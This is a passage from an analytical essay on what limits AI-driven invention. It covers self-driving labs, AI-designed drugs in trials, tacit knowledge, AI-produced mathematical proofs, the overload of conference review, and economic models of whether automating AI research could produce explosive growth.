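A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an AI agent that requested measurements in a chemistry lab, interpreted them, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. Chemists confirmed its interpretations. People set the project's limits in advance, and the system had to authorise and validate any operation that changed the state of the equipment. The agent's ranking matched the one from an ordinary script, so the experiment is better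 evidence that a lab can trust such an agent than that the agent can find things other methods miss.

Google tested a more ambitious loop in October 2026, in which AI agents designed molecules, ran experiments on a liquid-handling robot and revised their designs. According to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the software tracks the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and checks for collisions before it sends a command. While screening for a molecule that would recognise the protein myoglobin, the system identified what seemed to be a better candidate, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognise the protein. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls it a research prototype, and people still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

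Other groups have closed similar loops. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that researchers at the Swedish university added language models to a robot scientist called Eve, which posed questions about baker's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had an AI model design and revise biology experiments in Ginkgo's robotic lab, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such systems can close parts of the experimental loop within a limited set-up, which is far from a general scientist that needs no supervision.

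The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, has been running for about three years. It works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover. The lab then wakes a graduate student, who looks through its cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. AI has proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the robots' trouble with jams and spills is a clear example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical tasks people find easy are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning.

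The A-Lab's team reported its best-known result in *Nature* in 2023, saying the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The dispute was about how to interpret the results, not how the lab handled the samples, so making samples a hundred times faster does not mean making discoveries a hundred times faster.

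Writing instructions for lab robots is much less of an obstacle than it was. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an agent that turned scientists' requests into working lab protocols on the first attempt 97 percent of the time, but they tested it only in simulated labs. In a real lab, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people, so the standard of reliability has to be higher than for text.

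Much of the remaining work is mundane. R&D World lists ordering reagents, running the assay, capturing the data and feeding it into the next design, and suggests that the hypothesis is often the easy part. Research can speed up without robots doing all of this, because AI can also direct human technicians. The supply of skilled technicians then becomes the limit. More money can increase that supply, but only as fast as people can be trained.

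### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug development is the best example of how much waiting matters. New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for an approved rival. The FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But an approval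 would be weak evidence about AI, because the drug's designers started around 2016 with physics-based simulations and targeted a protein that another company was already pursuing and later validated with an approved drug.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a much better test because AI picked both the biological target and the molecule. It is being tested against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The discovery work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could exhale 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could exhale 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and split its patients between several groups. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first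 patient had received the drug in Phase III. That trial is due to enrol 320 people and assess them over 52 weeks, a period that more computing power cannot shorten.

AI-generated molecules have a mixed overall record in clinical trials. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 study in which 21 of the 24 that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, about 40 percent of an even smaller sample succeeded, which is no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the properties of the molecule, which AI is good at designing. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI has not yet made that much easier to predict.

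Even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect a cautious choice of projects. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* note that most AI programmes work on well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Prominent failures include a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics had identified with AI, which did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 AI drug companies by September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so lack of money is probably not the main reason for the slow results.

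### How much time faster discovery would save

A typical drug spends about 4.5 years in discovery. Clinical development then takes a median of 8.3 years, according to the review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If AI made discovery instant but trials took as long as they do now, the total would fall by 35 percent, from 12.8 years to 8.3. For cancer drugs, whose trials take 10.8 years on average, it would fall by only 29 percent.

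Better candidates would not shorten the trials of a drug that works, but they would reduce the time companies spend on drugs that don't. FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) put the pass rates at about 70 percent for Phase I, 33 percent for Phase II and 25 to 30 percent for Phase III. With 27.5 percent for the last, a new candidate's chance of passing all three is

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 6.4 percent

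Suppose that the three phases take 1.5, 2.5 and 4.3 years, and that a drug that fails does so at the end of a phase. The average candidate then spends

1.5 + 0.70 × 2.5 + 0.70 × 0.33 × 4.3 ≈ 4.2 years

in trials. Adding 4.5 years of discovery and dividing by the 6.4 percent chance of success gives about 138 years of project time for every drug that succeeds. If AI halved the failure rate in each phase, 36 percent of candidates would succeed instead.

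| | Time for one successful drug | Project time per successful drug, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12.8 years | 138 years |
| Instant discovery | 8.3 years | 67 years |
| Half as many failures in each phase | 12.8 years | 29 years |
| Both | 8.3 years | 17 years |

With both improvements, the same number of project teams would produce about eight times as many drugs a year. The first of the extra drugs would still take more than eight years to arrive. Drugs that depend on what doctors learned from earlier ones would also have to be developed one generation after another.

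The eightfold gain also assumes that project teams are the scarce resource. If companies are instead short of money and patients for Phase III trials, halving failures would yield only 2.3 times as many drugs from the same number of trials. Each successful drug now requires an average of 3.6 such trials, counting the failures, and would then require 1.6.

If project teams are the limit, fewer failures would therefore help more than instant discovery, and if Phase III trials are the limit, instant discovery would not help at all. But so far there is better evidence that AI speeds up discovery than that it reduces failures. Rentosertib's discovery took about a third of the usual time, while AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase II about as often as other drugs.

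### More experiments, or fewer

The most common reply is that AI can run many experiments at once. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that very advanced AIs could conduct millions of research projects in parallel and raise the world's innovative effort more than a hundredfold. It concedes in a footnote that physical work could significantly limit the effect on growth, but suggests that AI might design and remotely operate robots that can do everything people do with their hands.

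Running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time when they don't depend on one another. Suppose one compound in ten works. A lab that tests one at a time will need ten rounds on average to find one that works. If it tests ten at a time, the chance of at least one success per round is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, so it will need about 1.5 rounds on average. Running ten times as many experiments at once therefore cuts the waiting time by a factor of 6.5. With 100 at a time, the lab will almost certainly succeed in the first round, so adding more experiments will save almost no more time. If each experiment builds on the result of the last, running more of them at once may save no time at all.

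In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains that brute force has worked so well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a candidate answer at almost no cost, so AI can generate huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Simulation could replace some tests. Engineers already use it heavily where they know the equations well, but biologists usually lack such equations and need data instead. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape because laboratory scientists had spent about fifty years working out the structures it learned from. Nobody has comparable data on how whole human bodies respond to new drugs. Researchers will probably have to run many more experiments to collect it before simulation can replace many drug tests.

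AI might also make trials smaller by helping to find more effective drugs. The number of patients needed to detect a drug's effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months. He contrasts this with the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and expects that very effective drugs could take about a year from start to finish.

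The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly, and governments paid companies to build factories before those results came in. A treatment with a stronger effect can be tested on fewer patients, but this doesn't always shorten the time each patient has to be followed, because some diseases progress slowly and some side effects appear late. Amodei accepts this for drugs against ageing, which he says would need quicker ways of measuring success. How far regulators should relax the rules is partly a political choice.

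### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

These replies are part of a broader argument in the same essay. Economists ask how much output rises with one more unit of labour or capital. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks people should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

Amodei names five things that could limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Experiments can only go as fast as the cells, animals or hardware involved. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where physicists have more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are so chaotic that more intelligence barely improves predictions. Laws and people's habits restrict what anyone can do. Finally, physical laws can't be broken. Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as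 AI finds ways around some of them. For instance, it might replace a slow animal experiment with a faster test in cells.

For biology, he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He believes that enough talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, because many could have been made years earlier, and because they often come from small, poorly funded projects. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could also pursue many at once. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments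 take time and scientists have to repeat some of them.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery, but it only partly supports his argument. Biologists first noticed the strange repeated DNA in bacteria in 1987, but they didn't propose that it was an immune system until 2005. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. The immune-system idea came from comparing DNA sequences on a computer, which AI could have done much faster. But the comparison needed databases of viral DNA that laboratories had taken years to fill. So a smarter researcher could have saved some of the 25 years between the first observation and gene editing, though probably not most of them.

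Benjamin Jones designed his model of research partly to answer Amodei's question. When a third of research spending goes to machines, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up research by a third of 1 percent. That gain shrinks as machines get better at the same tasks and grows as they take on more tasks.

This fits Amodei's description of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods and either controls lab robots or tells people what to do, rather than a tool for analysing data. But if people still carry out the experiments, their work counts as a human task in Jones's model, however good the instructions are. Tenfold progress would then require AI to choose experiments so well that labs needed far fewer of them. Amodei and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether AI could do this in biology. Drugs from AI systems have had ordinary results in Phase II trials,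 which doesn't yet support Amodei's view. It doesn't refute his view either, because those systems were much weaker than the ones he describes.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's dangers, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judges the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

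### Factories and power stations

Once an invention works, somebody has to build the equipment to produce it. How long this takes varies a lot. The chipmaker TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to set up a large data centre in an empty factory in Memphis. Spending more speeds up construction when crews can work on many parts at once and the components are available, but it helps less when the equipment takes years to make.

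The effect on growth is easy to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument for explosive growth was that the economy could grow by 30 percent a year just by building more AI workers, which assumes that new capacity starts working at once. If it takes L years to build, the capacity that opens this year reflects what the economy could afford L years ago, when it was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies

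g × (1 + g)^L = 30 percent

Growth is 24 percent with a one-year delay, 21 percent with a two-year delay and 16 percent with a four-year delay. Construction times like TSMC's would therefore almost halve the growth rate, bringing it slightly below the 18 percent that counts as transformative in Jones's sense. Growth would still be far above today's 2 percent, as long as machines could do the building.

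## Unwritten knowledge, judgement and checking

Factories and laboratories depend on know-how as well as equipment, and much of that know-how has never been written down. Ramani and Wang argued in The Gradient that a large share of human knowledge is "tacit, unrecorded, and diffuse", and they took this as support for the idea that pure intelligence brings diminishing returns. If they are right, the obstacles to automating invention extend well beyond physical work, because an AI could read everything ever published and still lack much of what an experienced engineer or doctor knows.

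Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed "that we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people easily recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Friedrich Hayek had made a different point in 1945, while arguing against central planning. He thought an economy depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, who each know something about their own circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty.

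### Unwritten, unstatable and scattered knowledge

AI would need a different way to acquire each of these kinds of knowledge, which are easy to confuse. Some knowledge is just unwritten. Ramani and Wang were constantly surprised in their own work by questions that had no good answer online or in books, even though some expert knew the answer and hadn't bothered to write it down. Other knowledge can't be put into words, even by the expert who has it. Their examples are a master chef and the basketball player LeBron James. Scattered knowledge may be easy to state, but each person has only a small piece of it.

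| Knowledge | Can AI get it by searching? | By asking? | By practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten, such as an engineer's trick for restarting a machine | No | Yes, if the engineer has time and wants to help | Yes, but wastefully |
| Unstatable, such as a chef's sense of when a sauce is ready | No | Only a little | Yes, if attempts are cheap and the results are clear |
| Scattered, such as what customers would pay | Partly | Partly, since people don't always know and their answers go out of date | Partly, by making offers and seeing who accepts |

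Knowledge that people can't put into words is much less of an obstacle than it was in Polanyi's day. Computers then followed rules that programmers wrote, so they could do only what somebody could explain. Machine learning uses examples or feedback instead of rules, which is how computers became very good at recognising faces even though nobody had worked out how people do it. So a machine may be able to learn a skill that experts can't explain, but it needs enough examples or enough chances to try and fail.

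Ramani and Wang accept that AI may be able to learn by doing, but find this hard to imagine where mistakes have serious consequences, as in running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim. Practice would certainly be slow in such cases, but AI may need to do it only once, because a company can copy one system's learning to all the others, while every human apprentice has to start again. Such copying works better for general skills than for the quirks of a particular factory.

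People often reply that much supposedly missing knowledge is written down but hard to find. The answer may be in an old thesis or a forgotten online discussion, and an AI that searches well could be about as useful as a panel of experts. Ramani and Wang answer that experts are often too busy to write things down, and may become less willing to if AI will absorb what they know. Both points seem right, and there is no good estimate of how much knowledge is hard to find and how much was never written down. A lot of it is probably in companies' private emails and records, where lack of permission limits AI more than lack of ability.

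Wang's "Hayekian obstacle" makes scattered knowledge harder to get around, because no search can find information that doesn't exist until people act.

### Choosing questions and checking answers

Research judgement, which AI researchers often call "research taste", is the ability to choose which question or experiment is worth the effort. Checking whether a result is right is a separate and often easier skill. Another scientist can check a calculation in an afternoon, but it may take the field ten years to find out whether it was worth doing.

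In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what might stop AI from automating their own field. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

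Fifteen of them distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two argued instead that AI can easily produce large numbers of ideas, and that the challenge is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student expected this to be hard because most research ideas are mediocre, experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the few that are enormously valuable, and AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

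Simple arithmetic shows why the two may have a point. Suppose that one idea in 100 is good and testing an idea takes one experiment. A lab that picks ideas at random will need 100 experiments per success. Now suppose an AI recognises 90 percent of the good ideas and wrongly approves 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas it will approve 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so the lab will need 12 experiments per success. If the AI wrongly approves only 1 percent of the bad ideas, the lab will need about two. Producing ten times as many ideas of the same quality would not change the number of experiments per success in any of these cases.

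Better judgement could therefore make up for much slow laboratory work, as Amodei's hopes for biology require. But two people out of 25 is very few, the sample was not random, and only one author sorted the answers into themes. The interviews are useful for the reasoning they record, but they are weak evidence of what most AI researchers believe. A year later, 68 percent of the scientists in Liao and colleagues' study had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This suggests that AI's ideas are at least worth considering, though not that they are good.

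### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are good fields for testing these views because they need no laboratory and a computer can check the answers. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to verify, so an AI can check its own proofs without help from a person.

Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into Lean took experts a very long time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026, Meta published an AI translation of 26 textbooks, but the translation was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math then translated the classification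 of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no human had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

Lean matters because AI checks proofs written in ordinary prose less reliably than Lean checks formal ones. According to a feature in Nature, language models still miss many errors in prose proofs and report some that don't exist. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

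With this kind of feedback, AI solved many open problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The conjecture limits how strongly waves can focus when averaged over time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

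In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes another burst of results in November. By his account, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and then VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain algebraic formulas are to compute. OpenAI released its own proof of VP≠VNP later the same day.

The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The problem is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need roads. "Linear time" means that doubling the size of the network only doubles the work. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, and Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years working on it.

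### What people still contributed

The human share of this work shrank quickly. In May, Kearns and Roth reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch, so people still supplied the main line of the argument. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual input from people. The three researchers verified the algorithm, then simplified it and made the explanation clearer.

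Human and AI contributions are harder to separate in the Navier–Stokes proof. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents that worked on it. Two other mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been making progress on a closely related problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their work and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins, but Scientific American reported that the final solution followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

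People also chose the questions. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. It classed 63 percent as full solutions. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so about 9 percent of the attempts produced something worth publishing. Almost all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

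Good judgement about which problem to try matters much less when each attempt costs so little. Leech and colleagues put the cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 of OpenAI's attempts cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, or about $11,000 per result. OpenAI could afford more than 3,600 failures, but a mathematician who might spend two years on a problem has to choose carefully.

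Attempts that take little effort can also correct bad human judgement. In September, Quanta Magazine reported that AI had found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. The paper appears to have been wrong, and it was arguably one reason mathematicians had struggled to find the object.

### More papers than people can read

Once AI can produce and check proofs, the slowest step is understanding them. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this stage "digestion" and considers it "subjective and human-paced", according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that proofs also need explaining and that other mathematicians have to understand them (The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Working with academic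 communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The strain is easiest to see at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. That was slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 its programme committee had considered reasonable to expect, despite a limit of five papers per author. It works out to about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, and several people usually read each paper.

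Other conferences have seen similar growth. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions rose by 50 percent at one theory conference and 66 percent at another. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years. The STOC committee blames AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them or the field. It worries that such authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their results.

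STOC's new rules are meant to ensure that at least the authors understand each paper. They must submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work in person. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The conference also makes all submissions public, partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. The committee calls these rules experiments.

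Submissions are a poor measure of progress because many of the extra papers may be mediocre, as the committee expects. But they show how speeding up one step can overload the next. Scientists in other fields similarly report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Human understanding may not remain an essential step, however. If AI can use a new theorem to design a better product, invention can continue without anyone understanding the proof, although mathematicians would still want to understand it for their own reasons.

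### What the results imply for other fields

AI has solved mathematical problems, many of which had defeated very creative people for decades. This counts against the view that AI lacks creativity, at least where the goal is precise. Its success also suggests that AI can learn through practice some of the knowledge that people can't put into words. Mathematicians often can't explain why one approach to a problem feels promising, and a model that has worked through enormous numbers of checkable problems seems to have learned something that serves the same purpose.

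The results fit the minority view in the interviews, that the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, but they don't really test it, because rejecting a bad proof costs almost nothing compared with rejecting a bad drug. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts had been a clinical trial costing $10 million, the total would have been $40 billion, and the trials would have needed many patients. Fields like drug development still need people or AI systems with the judgement to rule out most of those trials beforehand.

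The results also don't show whether AI can choose good questions. Mathematicians had already published the conjectures and argued for years about which ones mattered, so they had done much of the judging before AI attempted any of them. Few other fields have a comparable list of open problems, and even fewer have one with answers that a computer can check. Software comes closest, because programs can test other programs.

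A proof is also several steps away from a working technology. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He expected some to become useful once mathematicians had understood the ideas in them, or once AI models had understood and applied them instead. The new algorithm for connecting networks, for example, settled a famous problem, but the best earlier method was already so close to linear time that the theoretical difference is a factor of less than five for any network anyone could build.

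## Whether automating AI research would clear the other obstacles

Discoveries become useful faster in AI research than in mathematics. A theorem may wait decades for an application, but an AI company that finds a better training method can use it in its next model. Many people therefore expect AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting intelligence to overcome the other obstacles to invention. Ramani and Wang had heard this reply more often than any other.

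In The Gradient, they answered that AI research faces many of the same hurdles. In 2023 AI developers depended on millions of people to label data, and one engineer described paying up to $300 for a single Socratic dialogue. They also doubted that intelligence would be enough, since some problems, such as predicting the future, might be too hard for any human or artificial brain. They wrote that we may need to solve all the other problems before we can build a machine that can solve them.

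The first part of this answer is less convincing than it used to be. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and researchers can measure much of their success directly, so it has few of the physical and social steps that slow drug development. Models also increasingly learn from problems whose answers a computer can check without human labels. The second part has held up better. Even if automated AI research led to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress take months or less, other fields would still need experiments, factories and customers.

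### A model of linked feedback loops

Tom Davidson, whose exchange with Benjamin Jones impressed Ramani and Wang, has since worked out the mathematics of the shortcut with three co-authors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy with four kinds of work: producing goods and services, improving AI software, improving computer chips, and all other research.

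AI does some of the tasks in each. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how efficiently the software uses them. Better software and better chips therefore add AI labour directly, and a larger economy can pay for more chips. Growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads, through all these routes together, to a further increase of more than 1 percent. The condition for this is

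f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in chip (hardware) research and f_A in all other research. Each β measures, as before, how quickly that kind of research gets harder. It is 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other technology. The last term also contains α, the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment and buildings, because higher productivity pays for more of these and so raises output again. With α at one third, the sum works out as follows:

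| Term | 13% automation everywhere | All software research, nothing else | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

The economy would cross the threshold if 13.4 percent of tasks were automated everywhere. Automating software research alone just reaches the threshold, so software would keep improving at a steady rate. But if 5 percent of tasks in the rest of the economy are also automated, Davidson and colleagues' simulation produces a singularity within six years.

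These requirements are low, and they depend heavily on chips, which account for two-thirds of the sum in the first case. The β of 0.2 fits the industry's history. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. So about four doublings of investment brought 20 doublings of computing power. This trend may not continue, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. If β were 1 for chips, as it is for software, AI would have to automate 29 percent of tasks everywhere.

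### The same model with bottlenecks

These figures all assume no bottlenecks, because the baseline model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. If σ were 0.5 and the automated 5 percent of production tasks made up 5 percent of costs, infinitely productive AI would raise output only once, by about 5 percent.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with bottlenecks, but only if automation keeps removing the remaining human tasks fast enough and eventually removes them all. A one-off jump to 5 or 13 percent automation no longer has a lasting effect. This is much closer to the sceptics' position than the baseline result is, and the remaining disagreement is about how fast automation will spread. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic,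 take the result as indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion. But they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how tightly those tasks would limit progress.

### Returns to AI research

The β of 1 for software is also uncertain, and a small change in it determines whether automated software research speeds up or slows down. Researchers usually discuss it in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, r equals 1/β. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

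Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r by comparing gains in efficiency with the number of research papers. Its central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). An earlier estimate for computer chess, by other researchers, was 0.83. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

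Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a technique inspired by computer vision that most language models use. They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Its spending on computing was growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. On the logarithmic scale that economists use for growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, then

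r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold.

### Computing power for experiments

That calculation should include computing power because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A company that automated its research might run millions of automated researchers, but their experiments would have to share the same chips.

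If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, a 1 percent increase in researchers alone raises research effort by only a third of 1 percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below 1 and lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. But the result depends heavily on the weight, because the figure for language models would be 1.04 if researchers had a weight of 0.55 instead of a third.

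Even this correction assumes a σ of 1 between researchers and computing power. If they are complements, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a mild bottleneck, with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, progress would be only twice as fast.

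Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got contradictory results. In the first, researchers can readily make up for a shortage of computing power. In the second, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, researchers hardly help at all without more chips.

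So a lot depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed number of chips could therefore run more and more experiments, as long as the experiments didn't have to get bigger. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they might have to. In the main stage of training, algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly in ever-larger models, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of useful methods to find. But human researchers may have found methods of this kind because they kept getting more chips, and automated researchers with fewer chips might look for different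 methods.

### Limits on working in parallel

Doubling the number of researchers does not help if the new ones only duplicate the others' work. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but in them enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

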